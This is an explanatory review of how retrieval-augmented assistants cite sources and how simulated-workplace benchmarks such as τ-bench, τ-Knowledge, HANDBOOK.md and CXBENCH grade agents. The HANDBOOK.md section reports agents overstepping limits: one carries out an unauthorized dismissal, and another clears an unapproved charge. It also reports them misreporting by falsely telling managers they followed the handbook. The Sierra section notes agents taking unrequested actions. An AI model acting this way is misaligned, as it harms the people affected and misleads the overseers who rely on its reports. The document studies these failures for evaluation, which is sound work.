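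Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, reran the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a comparison without the planted phrase. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead. The citation switched in this way for 9.1% to 14.8% of cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from other web text. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, while Command R+, in Wallat's test, could add a citation without dropping the original. This difference may explain part of the gap between their figures and Wallat's.

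The comparison mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. When a citation anywhere in the answer counted, the rate was 79% to 90% with the planted phrase. Without the phrase it was 100%, because the researchers had selected those passages for being cited. Counting only citations attached to the right sentence reduced the effect to between 11% and 20%.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model with rewards for correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that all these results have a more charitable reading, since the planted words are in the passage and a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite that passage.

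Whether a model cites a document seems to depend partly on matching names. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a sentence containing the answer and once with an irrelevant sentence. The researchers copied internal values from one run into the other and recorded whether the model became more likely to start a citation. Swapping the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The values at the answer itself had less influence than the researchers expected. The test covered one small model and very short documents, but it suggests that an assistant could cite a page because it names the same product as the customer.

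A citation is also poor evidence that an assistant followed a rule, and agents in simulated workplaces have cited the very sections they broke.

### Altering or removing the evidence

Abbas and colleagues adapted the substitution method of Longpre and colleagues to test more directly whether the answer came from the passages. They took a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the old value, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

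Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of those claims carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. The share of claims from memory depends on how much the value in the passage was changed. Qwen2.5-14B kept the old value in 8.5% of cases when the year was changed by 2 to 5 years, and in 17.6% when it was changed by 120 to 200. This fits the ClashEval finding that models are less likely to adopt values far from their own.

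The researchers' first version of the test roughly doubled these rates by mistake, because it changed the text of passages but not their titles. The model could still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics".

When Qwen2.5-7B could give the value without any passages, 13.2% of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% when it couldn't. Claims about a shop's own rules should mostly resemble the second group, except where common practice leads the model to expect a particular value. A firm can run the same test on its assistant by changing "14 days" to "19 days" throughout a test copy of the policy, including headings and summaries. If the assistant still answers "14 days", the link beneath the answer is not evidence that it used the page.

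Removing a passage is less informative than changing it. Abbas and colleagues removed each passage in turn, measured how much less likely the model's answer became, and used that drop to distinguish claims from memory from claims based on the passages. Given one claim of each kind, the method identified them correctly 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small drop doesn't show where the answer came from, because another passage or the model's memory can often supply the same answer.

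### Judging support

People who audit whether citations support an answer have to set aside what they believe about the subject. *ragR* (2026) told its annotators to judge only whether the supplied text supported each statement, not whether the statement was true in general.

Annotators agree fairly well when the categories are clear. Seo and colleagues had three annotators label 200 samples for each of their measures, and agreement was at least 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), three experts graded each of 1,994 answers, including 346 about corporate documents, with a kappa of 0.79. Judging whether a model used a passage is harder. When Abbas and colleagues showed three annotators the altered passages and the answers, kappa between pairs of annotators was only 0.49 to 0.60.

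Annotators can agree and still miss errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two annotators rechecked 408 answers in RAGTruth, a widely used test set, and raised the number of passages marked unsupported from 86 to 865. Yu's team relabelled a larger part of the set and found 1.68 times more cases than in the original labels. Earlier tests had therefore penalized checkers for flagging real errors.

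Automatic judges can audit hundreds of thousands of citations, but they are sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. In *InsightRAG* (2026), a judge model agreed with a human check on 20 of 24 citations and was more lenient than the human on the other four. The scorer in the wiki experiment wrongly failed an answer that gave a medical risk ratio of 1.38, because the cited table listed 1.37. The table listed both figures, under two definitions of the outcome, and the answer had reported them correctly. A judge could make the same mistake with a policy that sets 14 days for mainland stores and 45 for island ones.

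The choice of judge model can also change the result. In *OpenBioRQ*, the share of wrong papers was 15.9% with one judge model and 10.6% with another for the same citations. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test on internal company documents, strips citations before a model grades whether the answer is correct, because the look of an answer may also affect the grade.

Small entailment models have a more serious weakness, which is that they can miss a direct contradiction between two numbers. Abbas and colleagues applied four of them to the answers from their altered passages, and none did better than chance at distinguishing claims based on the passages from claims based on memory. They attribute this to answering models picking citations that agree with what they have already written. But the test had removed the original value from every passage, so the checkers were missing contradictions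 of this kind. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average support score was higher for claims based on memory (0.33) than for claims based on the passages (0.21). A firm shouldn't rely on such a checker to detect that an answer gives 30 days when the cited page gives 14. Ordinary code can compare the numbers, and a stronger model or a person can judge the rest.

### Accurate citations that mislead

Even a perfect judge of whether citations support an answer can pass a misleading one. In an example from Yu and colleagues, one sentence of a subscription policy allows eligible users to request a seven-day extension of a free trial, and an earlier sentence limits eligibility to new users who have verified their identity. Suppose a returning customer asks for more time and the assistant replies, "Eligible users may request one extension of seven days", citing the sentence about extensions. Citation precision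 and recall are both 100%, but the answer omits that only new users are eligible, so the customer can't tell that they don't qualify.

Both measures check only the sentences in the answer, so they can't detect omissions. Checking only a small part of the page can also favour the worse answer. In Yu's example, a more careful answer says that verified new users can receive the extension. No two neighbouring sentences of the policy fully support that claim, and a check of each pair found it unsupported. The claim passed only when the judge model received the whole text.

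Auditors can catch such omissions by starting from the policy instead of the answer. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* lists the facts a complete answer needs and counts how many the assistant included. For the coat shop, the list for a sale item would include the exception for faults, even if that exception appears in the next paragraph. Someone who knows the policy has to write these lists, but auditors can reuse them until the policy changes. Auditors should also ask each question on behalf of customers in different situations, since a missing condition may matter to only some of them.

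### What readers do with citations

Direct evidence on how readers use citations is thin. Seo and colleagues write that users rarely verify cited pages, and van Dort and Heuss write that explanations raise trust in AI output even when they are misleading. Both statements rest on earlier research, and neither team measured readers' behaviour.

In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study with physicians in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors said they looked at the references to judge their reliability, which gave them a sense of security. One preferred the search assistant Perplexity because it shows its sources, and described checking which ones it used. That is quicker than reading a source to see whether it supports a particular claim. These doctors had the training to evaluate what they opened, and the interviews don't show how often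 they checked.

Customers have less time and expertise. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, argues that checking becomes an extra task once the interface has given a convenient answer.

Links that take users straight to the cited text may help them check citations. Bloomberg added such links to a later version of its assistant, which also highlights the cited text. Over five months with more than 200 users, positive ratings were 28% higher, in relative terms, than for the earlier system. However, the new version also changed how the assistant wrote its answers, and Kabra and colleagues caution that the ratings don't isolate the effect of the citations. They don't report how many users opened a link.

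To test whether people check answers against the cited pages, a firm could give paid testers a set of answers, some with links to pages that contradict them, and count how many testers notice. Giving other testers the same answers without links would show whether links make people more likely to believe a wrong answer. Counting clicks wouldn't show whether people check, because someone can open a long page and never reach the relevant clause.

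## Simulated workplaces and customer conversations

An assistant that can issue refunds may act wrongly even when every answer it writes has a good citation, and a firm can't safely measure how often this happens by testing the assistant on real customers. Researchers instead build a simulated company with invented records, written rules and software tools, and give the assistant tasks there. They usually call the assistant an agent, because it acts as well as answers. In many of these tests, a second language model plays the customer.

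In a test for the coat shop, the researchers might give the simulated customer private instructions saying that it bought a coat in a sale 20 days ago, wants cash back, and should mention the broken zip only if someone asks whether the coat is faulty. The agent receives the customer's first message, the returns policy, and tools that look up orders, request inspections and pay refunds. After the conversation, a program checks the shop's records. The agent passes if they match the records that correct handling would have produced, which here show a requested inspection and no refund.

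This kind of grading is fast and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation, but it misses false statements that leave the records unchanged. An agent that requests the inspection but also promises the customer cash by Friday, without authorization, still passes. A test that checked only the records would also have missed Air Canada's error, because the chatbot's false statement about bereavement fares changed nothing in the airline's systems.

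### τ-bench and its successors

Many of these tests follow the design of τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, released in June 2024. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop and must follow a policy of a few pages. τ²-bench added technical support for mobile phones, where the customer also has tools and the agent must explain how to use them.

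Leading models now pass most of these tasks. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the tests into Japanese and corrected them. Claude Fable 5 passed 90.7% of the airline tasks, 84.5% of the shop tasks and 99.4% of the phone-support tasks.

Errors in the original tests caused some of the failures. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, from a university project that evaluates agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes the remaining 26 tasks and the reasons for excluding the others. In some of the excluded tasks, the answer key contradicted the policy, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. For example, the key expected the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids cancelling.

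Sierra has since corrected many tasks, and its *τ³-Bench*, which announces the latest version, credits outside audits, especially one by Amazon. Yano and colleagues still found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. In one kind, the customer has several payment cards and no instructions about which to use, so the agent passes only if it happens to pick the card in the answer key. They also found that the scoring software discarded attempts in which a model kept returning empty replies, instead of counting them as failures. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its airline attempts that way and scored 93.3%, which fell to 28.7% when the scoring was corrected.

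Even a deserved high score doesn't show that an agent follows the whole policy. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) used two models to identify which rules each τ³-bench airline task tempts the agent to break. According to one model, 31% of the policy's rules had at least three such tasks each; according to the other, 46% did. The remaining rules had few such tasks or none.

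### A bank with 698 documents

The older tests put the whole policy in the agent's prompt. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) requires the agent to search for it. The test is set in an invented bank with 698 documents about accounts, cards and internal procedures. Its 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each. The documents name tools that aren't in the agent's starting list, so an agent that doesn't find the procedure for replacing a card can't replace one.

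In one task, a customer asks the bank to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. One document bars customers with a closed account from opening a business account. Another requires customers to have held an account for 14 days before opening a savings account, and closing the old checking account would leave this customer with only a 12-day-old one. Following the requested order would block both new accounts. The agent has to open the new accounts first, explain why, and then close the old ones.

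Shi and colleagues varied how the agents accessed the documents. The table gives the share of attempts that passed, with each model set to reason at length.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| All 698 documents in the prompt | 11.9% | Too long for the model | 8.8% |
| Vector search | 24.7% | 19.6% | 18.6% |
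| Command-line search of the files | 25.5% | 24.7% | 20.6% |
| Only the documents the task needs | 32.7% | 39.7% | 36.3% |

In the last row, the agent starts with exactly the documents it needs, so it can't fail because a search missed one or because irrelevant pages distracted it. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed 60.3% of attempts, so most of its failures would remain even with perfect search. The best scores with and without search, 25.5% and 39.7%, belong to different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much searching lowers performance. Having the right documents added 15 points to Opus's best search result and only 7 to GPT-5.2's.

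Other results in the paper suggest that search was only part of the problem. Adding a reranker made no statistically significant difference to how many tasks agents passed. With command-line search, GPT-5.2 retrieved 46% of the needed material and Opus 62%, yet their scores were nearly equal. Agents did worse with the whole library in the prompt than when they searched it, although the library was only about 195,000 tokens. Newer models find text in long inputs more reliably, so that gap may have narrowed.

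Speed also matters in practice, since few customers would wait three minutes for every reply. With command-line search, GPT-5.2 took a median of 187 seconds to reply to each customer message, while Opus took 21.

Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failures and then grouped the explanations. About 23% involved inefficient searching or unfounded assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the question was about credit cards. About 14.5% involved products whose terms interact. Some documents advertised a higher savings rate for customers who also took a particular credit card, and agents recommended the pair even though another savings account paid more on its own.

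In about 5% of failures, agents did things in the wrong order. In one task, the customer wanted to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects increases while a dispute is pending. In about 4% of failures, agents believed customers without checking. In one task, the bank's system listed a dispute as under review, the customer said the bank had approved it, and many agents paid the credit.

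These four groups cover slightly less than half of the failures, and the shares are rough because models did much of the sorting. The last group is small, but a shop should take it seriously because customers may mistake "under review" for "approved" or simply lie that a manager has agreed.

### Passing once and passing every time

The same agent can handle a task correctly in one conversation and wrongly in the next. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent passes the same task in all of $k$ independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. If the agent passes task $i$ with probability $p_i$, then for $N$ tasks

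$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^{\,k}$$

GPT-5.2 with vector search had a pass^1 of 24.7%. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have passed all four attempts only

$$0.247^4\approx 0.004$$

or 0.4% of the time. Its actual pass^4 was 13.4%. The tasks varied greatly in difficulty, and the agent passed some of them every time.

The published figures are detailed enough to reconstruct how many tasks GPT-5.2 passed zero, one, two, three or four times. With four attempts per task, a task that the agent passed $c$ times contributes $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{4}{k}$ to the estimate of pass^k. Only one breakdown of the 97 tasks by number of passes fits GPT-5.2's scores for one to four attempts (24.7%, 17.0%, 14.4% and 13.4%). The same calculation works for Claude Opus 4.5 when it had the needed documents.

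| Passes in four attempts | Tasks: GPT-5.2, vector search | Tasks: Claude Opus 4.5, needed documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 43 |
| 1 | 14 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 13 | 26 |

GPT-5.2 passed 27 tasks on some attempts but not all, and those tasks account for 44 of its 96 successful attempts. If a firm tried each task once and trusted the agent with every task it passed, nearly half of those tasks would be ones the agent sometimes fails. A firm should therefore repeat each test several times before relying on a pass.

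Pass^1 is still the better estimate of what happens to a single customer, who makes one attempt. Pass^4 matters because a shop gets the same request repeatedly, and customers with identical coats should get the same answer.

### Working from a company handbook

In *HANDBOOK.md*, the test in which GPT-5.5 carried out an unauthorized dismissal, the agent plays an office employee and receives a short request, such as handling the day's unread emails according to the handbook. There is no simulated customer. The agent has the company's files, email, chat and often a calendar, and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages that it must open and read. The 65 tasks cover finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. Experts wrote ten handbooks, and the task builders then changed names, limits and deadlines for each task, so a model can't rely on a version it has seen before.

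Programs check 824 criteria, about 13 per task. Of these, 592 test whether the agent did what the handbook requires, and 232 test whether it did something forbidden. In one task, the agent has to schedule three exit interviews in a calendar that already holds 283 events. The calendar must end with exactly 286 events, so an agent that also deletes or adds something else fails the check.

An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. In the paper, published in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate, at 36.2%. The best model from another developer, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 23.5%. The researchers found four recurring patterns in the failed attempts they read, but they don't report how common each one is.

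Agents obeyed orders from people who had no authority to give them. In one case, a vice-president without that authority ordered a dismissal in an official-sounding email that was not intended to trick the agent. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, searched for the written authorization that the handbook required, found none and went ahead anyway.

Agents also ignored the results of their own checks. One handbook required a manager's approval, posted in a particular chat channel, for any item above $5,000. The approval there for a $7,500 charge came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the charge, found the message and looked up five people's profiles to learn who had written it. Partway through its reasoning, it mistook the analyst for the finance controller and cleared the charge. It then told the real controller that every item above $5,000 had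 documented approval.

In other attempts, agents skipped the check and assumed that it had succeeded. A pharmacy's handbook prohibited sending insurers requests based on laboratory results more than six months old. The patient's result was from 29 September 2025 and the task took place on 30 March 2026, one day too late. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the result file, even though the date was in the filename.

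In nearly every failed attempt, the agent ended by reporting that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. Gemini reported that it had worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". A manager who reads only such summaries will miss these failures, so someone has to check the actual records.

*HANDBOOK.md* attributes all four patterns to the agent treating the handbook as one more source of information, whose influence fades as the task goes on, instead of as an authority over every action. This explanation is plausible given the examples, but the researchers did not test it. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. It raised Opus 4.8's score by 3 points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered that of GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, by 2.7. The researchers recommend enforcing the most important rules in code outside the model.

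### One mistake allowed

Strict grading makes a low score look worse than it may be. As an illustration, an agent that met each of 13 criteria 89% of the time, independently of the others, would pass

$$0.89^{13}\approx 0.22$$

or 22% of attempts. That is about what the leading models scored when Surge AI, the company behind the test, released it in June. Allowing one missed criterion raised Opus 4.8's score at its maximum reasoning setting from 21.9% to about 46%, and GPT-5.5's from 21.5% to about 32%.

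In about a quarter of its attempts, Opus missed exactly one criterion. *HANDBOOK.md* argues that the missed criterion is often a control, such as an approval or a hold, which would make the near miss a serious failure. But the paper doesn't count how many near misses were of that kind. A firm that runs a similar test should report broken controls separately from small mistakes, so that an agent that pays an unapproved charge doesn't get the same score as one that puts the wrong heading on an email.

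### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better on both tests. In late November 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard for the bank test, with 51.3%. Grok 4.6 scored 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 50.5%. On the handbook tasks, where no model had passed 25% in June, Surge AI's *Benchmarks* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 52.3%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 47.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 47.1%.

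A change in the setup may explain some of the improvement on the bank test, but probably only a little, because GPT-5.2 scored between 23.5% and 25.5% with every search method in the original paper. In that paper, Shi and colleagues gave each agent one search method at a time. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a later update, describes runs in which agents could choose among keyword search, vector search and a command line, with reasoning at its maximum. GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of attempts in those runs. Artificial Analysis doesn't list the search tools next to its scores.

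Consistency has improved less clearly. In Sierra's update, GPT-5.5 passed 20.6% of tasks on all four attempts (pass^4). Sierra compares this with 9.3% for GPT-5.2 with command-line search, but GPT-5.2 had already reached 13.4% with vector search. Using the vector-search result, pass^4 was 54% of pass^1 for GPT-5.2 and 55% for GPT-5.5. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 15 models and two other benchmarks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Accuracy had risen over two years of releases, but their combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability had improved only slightly.

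Sierra also describes three habits of the stronger agents. They search again when the customer mentions something new, such as a medical emergency, that may make another procedure apply. They search more precisely, with GPT-5.5 making 9.1 searches per task compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. And they stop when they have finished, whereas other models often add actions that look helpful, such as filing a fraud dispute for a customer who asked only for a new card. Such unrequested actions matter to any firm that lets an agent change records. Sierra gives no counts for these habits apart from the number of searches.

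The handbook scores could overstate how well a model follows an unfamiliar handbook. Surge AI has published all 65 tasks and describes them as suitable for training agents as well as testing them, so a developer could have trained a model on these tasks or similar ones. There is no evidence that any developer did so, but a firm can avoid this uncertainty by testing with its own rules.

### Right result, wrong steps

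Comparing records at the end can't show whether the agent followed the required procedure. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) grades the result and the procedure separately. Its 120 tasks cover banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits.

In one example, a customer tells a bank about an unauthorized transaction. If the bank requires written confirmation, a US rule called Regulation E says it must tell the customer and give the address to send it to. Suppose two agents file identical disputes, but only one of them gives this notice. The bank's records would be the same, but one customer wouldn't know that they still have to send written confirmation.

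Seven models completed 840 conversations. They reached the right result in 69.3% of conversations, but did so while following the procedure in only 13.8%. Another 55.5% were what Yu and colleagues call false passes, in which the result was correct but at least one step was missing, out of order or forbidden. False passes therefore made up four out of five correct results. In banking, the models reached the right result in 94.3% of conversations, but did so while following the procedure in only 5.7%.

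Code checked things like the order of events, and a language model judged the rest, including whether the agent had made misleading promises. The model alone was responsible for 329 of the 466 false passes, so its accuracy matters. An expert graded 120 of the conversations and agreed with 95% of the model's failing verdicts but only 70% of its passing ones, so the model was slightly too lenient on that sample. But the researchers had used the same conversations to refine the judge, and the expert was a software engineer rather than a lawyer.

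The 13.8% also depends on how the researchers counted. A single fault, however minor, fails the conversation, and the choice of checks can change the result greatly. GPT-5.4 passed both tests in 20.8% of conversations when the surrounding software submitted the final request, but in only 0.8% when the agent could submit requests itself. Dropping the checks about who submits raised the second figure to 18.3%. The seven models didn't include the strongest available in October. The study is good evidence that counting correct results hides procedural failures, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to a real call centre.

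### How realistic the tests are

These scores are not estimates of how often an agent fails with real customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed at most 22.4% of attempts at the bank test when it had to search. At the simulated insurance company in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), the same model gave the right answer about 90% of the time. The difference comes largely from the tasks. Few customers ask a question that takes 18 documents to answer, and a shop whose customers mostly ask about the return period should expect a far lower error rate than the one on the bank test.

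The insurance test also shows that agents can bring in products from their training. When recommending insurance, two small OpenAI models named products that weren't in the company's guidelines 58% to 66% of the time. As a result, they asked irrelevant questions to gather facts for policies the company didn't sell.

Simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones in some ways. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that those in the bank test don't make grammatical mistakes, use local expressions or vary in how much they know about banking. Models playing customers also tend to volunteer everything at once. Dsouza and colleagues had to limit theirs to two facts per reply, because otherwise the agents never needed to ask good questions. But a simulated customer can also make a task impossible by inventing a detail. Two annotators found such errors in only 4 of 194 conversations from the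 bank test, too few to explain the low scores.

The bank's documents are tidier than most real libraries. The researchers had language models write them from a single structured list of products and rules, partly to avoid accidental contradictions. Real collections have outdated pages and departments that disagree. The handbook test is closer to this, since experts adapted its handbooks from real policies and some workspaces contain old versions of files. Expert review also makes a difference. Professional underwriters accepted only 55% of the first insurance tasks as realistic, but 88% after the researchers revised how they generated them.

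The handbook test is also unrealistic because the agent can't ask its employer questions. A human assistant who received an odd dismissal order would probably call the human resources director. The agent can still pass by holding the request and notifying the right person, so the rule against questions doesn't excuse the dismissal. But the rule may explain some failures in tasks with vague instructions.

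Several of the organizations behind these tests sell products or services that benefit from the publicity when leading models fail. Sierra sells customer-service agents, Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, and Snorkel AI, which built the insurance test, also sells data services. Genesys, which makes call-centre software, helped to fund *CXBENCH* and employs one of its authors. But Sierra and Surge AI have published their tasks and code, which has allowed outsiders to find faults, as Yano's team did with τ-bench. A firm deciding whether to deploy an agent should give more weight to the recorded failures than to the headline percentages. It can also turn those failures into its own tests, using cases such as an approval from the wrong person, a document one day out of date, or a customer who claims the refund has already been agreed.

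## Trials of methods that keep answers within the documents

An assistant that can pay refunds needs limits on its actions, but a wrong statement alone cost Air Canada $812.02. Developers can reduce wrong statements by changing how the model writes answers or by checking each answer before the customer sees it.

### Instructions and worked examples

The easiest method is to tell the model to answer only from the passages. In Mohammadi's test and in *MisleadQA*, this prevented many unsupported answers, though in *MisleadQA* it also lowered accuracy on questions that could be answered from the passages.

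Developers often add a few worked examples to the prompt. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using questions about the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre. They used five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, small enough for a bank to run on its own computers if it can't send confidential questions to an outside provider. The prompt contained three examples, including one of how to respond when the passages don't contain the answer.

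The researchers scored the answers with a measure called RePASs, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{RePASs}=\frac{E-C+O+1}{3}$$

Here $E$ is how well the passages support the answer's sentences, $C$ is how strongly the passages contradict those sentences, and $O$ is the share of the obligations in the passages that the answer covers. Small neural networks estimate all three.

Worked examples raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.668 to 0.725, barely changed that of Gemma-3-12B, and lowered those of the other three models. According to the researchers, the weaker models copied the short length of the examples and so left out obligations. Teuken-7B covered 33% of the obligations without examples and 26% with them. A shop that gives its assistant a few short sample answers could also get replies that omit the exception for faulty items, so it should test the examples on the model it plans to use.

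### Training on relevant and irrelevant passages

Retrieval-aware fine-tuning (RAFT) changes the model itself by training it on questions that come with a mixture of useful and useless passages. Deußer and colleagues supplied the right passage and three irrelevant ones for 70% of the training questions, and four irrelevant ones for the rest. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers, with instructions to use only the supplied passages and to state when they didn't answer the question. Each training set had only 150 to 200 examples.

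Training failed for technical reasons on two of the five models. The table shows the RePASs scores of the other three, and the result of a control in which two models answered without any passages.

| Model | Plain prompt | With worked examples | After RAFT | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.668 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.657 |
| Teuken-7B | 0.673 | 0.662 | 0.713 | 0.662 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.666 | Not tested |

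RAFT improved all three models, but the last column shows that a higher RePASs score is poor evidence that an answer came from the documents. Models that had never seen the rulebook passages misstated obligations and cited nothing, yet they scored within 0.011 of models that had seen the passages. Vague answers can score well because they contradict very little, and a generic sentence about regulation usually resembles some sentence in the passages.

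Coverage of obligations is more informative. Qwen covered 17% without passages, 30% with them and 41% after RAFT, which suggests that the training helped it use the text. However, long lists also raise coverage. An untrained DeepSeek model covered 88% of the obligations, but the passages supported its sentences less well than any other model's. The right passage was missing from 30% of the training questions, which should teach the model to decline to answer in such cases, but the study does not score this separately. Joren and colleagues tried similar training and found that it can backfire.

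The benefit also depended on the type of document. When the researchers tested the same trained models on Australian case law, Qwen and Gemma-2 scored lower than their untrained versions, and only Teuken kept an advantage. Training a model on a firm's returns policy may therefore not help it with the firm's employment contracts.

### Quoting word for word

Some firms need the exact words of a document. In aircraft maintenance, for example, a paraphrased procedure may not comply with the approved manual. A model told to quote can still alter the quotation. Signé, Moreno and colleagues prevent this with constrained decoding, in which software restricts the tokens the model can write next (*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026).

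The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket, which starts a quotation. From then on, the software looks up which tokens would continue a passage word for word. Normally the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $\ell(v)$, and a higher score means a higher probability. The software replaces these scores with

$$\ell'(v)=\begin{cases}\ell(v) & \text{if } v \text{ continues the quotation or closes the bracket}\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

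A score of minus infinity gives a token zero probability. If the coat shop's assistant has written "[Customers have" and the only matching passage continues with "14 days", the model can only write "14" or close the bracket, not write "30".

Signé and colleagues compared this with a method in which the model writes its own quotations between brackets, using three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. When the models wrote freely, between 64% and 87% of quotations were exact, averaged over four sets of questions. With the constraint, 98.5% to 100% were exact. The remaining failures seem to have occurred because a model sometimes wrote the bracket and the next letter as a single token, such as "[S", which the software didn't recognize as the start of a quotation.

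The constraint slows the assistant. On medical questions with long passages, answers took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds with the constraint and 1.6 to 2.5 without it. The firm also needs control over the model's token scores, which providers of commercial models often don't allow. The firm can get much of the benefit by letting the model write freely, then using ordinary code to reject any quotation that doesn't appear in the passages.

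The guarantee covers only the wording of a quotation, so a model can still quote the wrong passage. On a set of multiple-choice medical questions, at least 98% of the constrained quotations were exact, but the quoted text included the right answer for only 44% to 54% of questions. That test depended more on medical knowledge than on reading, but a policy assistant can make the same kind of mistake. For example, if the search also returns the shop's old page, the assistant could exactly quote the outdated line "Customers have 30 days".

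The model can also end a quotation too early. The shop's second clause is "Sale items can be returned only for store credit". An assistant that closes the bracket after "Sale items can be returned" quotes the policy exactly but misleads the customer. Requiring the model to quote whole clauses would prevent this, although it wouldn't make the model include an exception from the next paragraph. The method also doesn't guarantee that the words outside the brackets are faithful to the policy.

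### Choosing among several drafts

Another approach is to generate several answers and choose the one most like the others, on the theory that correct answers tend to resemble each other more than wrong ones do. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2026) describes HUMBR, a system at Meta that uses this approach to help lawyers turn regulations into specifications for engineers.

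Four models each write four drafts, at different settings of a parameter that controls how much their wording varies. The system then compares each pair of drafts $a$ and $b$:

$$U(a,b)=0.65\cos(a,b)+0.35\,\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b)$$

The first term is the cosine similarity of the drafts' embeddings. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two drafts share in the same order. The system selects the draft with the highest average similarity to the pool, or abstains if that average is below 0.8.

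Two legal experts compared the drafts blind, and the researchers kept only the cases where both agreed. The experts preferred HUMBR's draft in 30 cases and the human lawyers' draft in 7. They also preferred HUMBR's drafts, 17 to 2, over those from a method in which a model picks the most consistent answer itself. HUMBR's drafts contradicted the source in 2.5% of cases, compared with 4.7% for the lawyers' drafts. But 25.2% of HUMBR's drafts contained references without a citation, about twice the human rate. Often the model had calculated a number that the regulation implied but didn't state.

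The system beat the lawyers partly because of how the trial was designed. The experts saw short sections in isolation. The lawyers had defined terms once for the whole document, as they normally do, so their sections looked incomplete, while the system repeated the definitions in each section. The trial also didn't compare the system with a single draft from one model. The paper's tests on public benchmarks did include that comparison. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of true and informative answers rose from 69.5% with one draft to 80.3% when HUMBR chose among eight.

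Agreement between drafts is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the drafts share the same errors. Fang and colleagues give an example in which each of 16 drafts has a 10% chance of being wrong and the system accepts an answer only if at least 70% of the drafts agree. If errors were independent, it would accept a wrong answer about once in 100 million cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between drafts from the same model, that rises to about once in 10,000. The second figure still assumes that different models make independent errors. In a policy assistant, all 16 drafts would rely on the same retrieved passages, so one outdated page could make them all wrong in the same way.

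The similarity formula can also miss differences in numbers. "Customers have 14 days to return an item" and "Customers have 30 days to return an item" share seven of their eight words, so their ROUGE-L score is 0.875. If their embeddings have a similarity of 0.95, a plausible value for sentences this close, then $U$ is about 0.92. A pool split evenly between the two answers would exceed the threshold of 0.8, so the system would answer instead of abstaining. A firm using this method for customer questions should compare numbers and dates separately.

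### How a groundedness check works

The methods so far affect how the assistant produces an answer. A groundedness check tests whether the supplied passages support each claim in the finished answer. Suppose the coat shop's search has found all three clauses of the returns policy, and the assistant writes, "You have 30 days to return an item, sale items qualify for store credit, and return postage is free."

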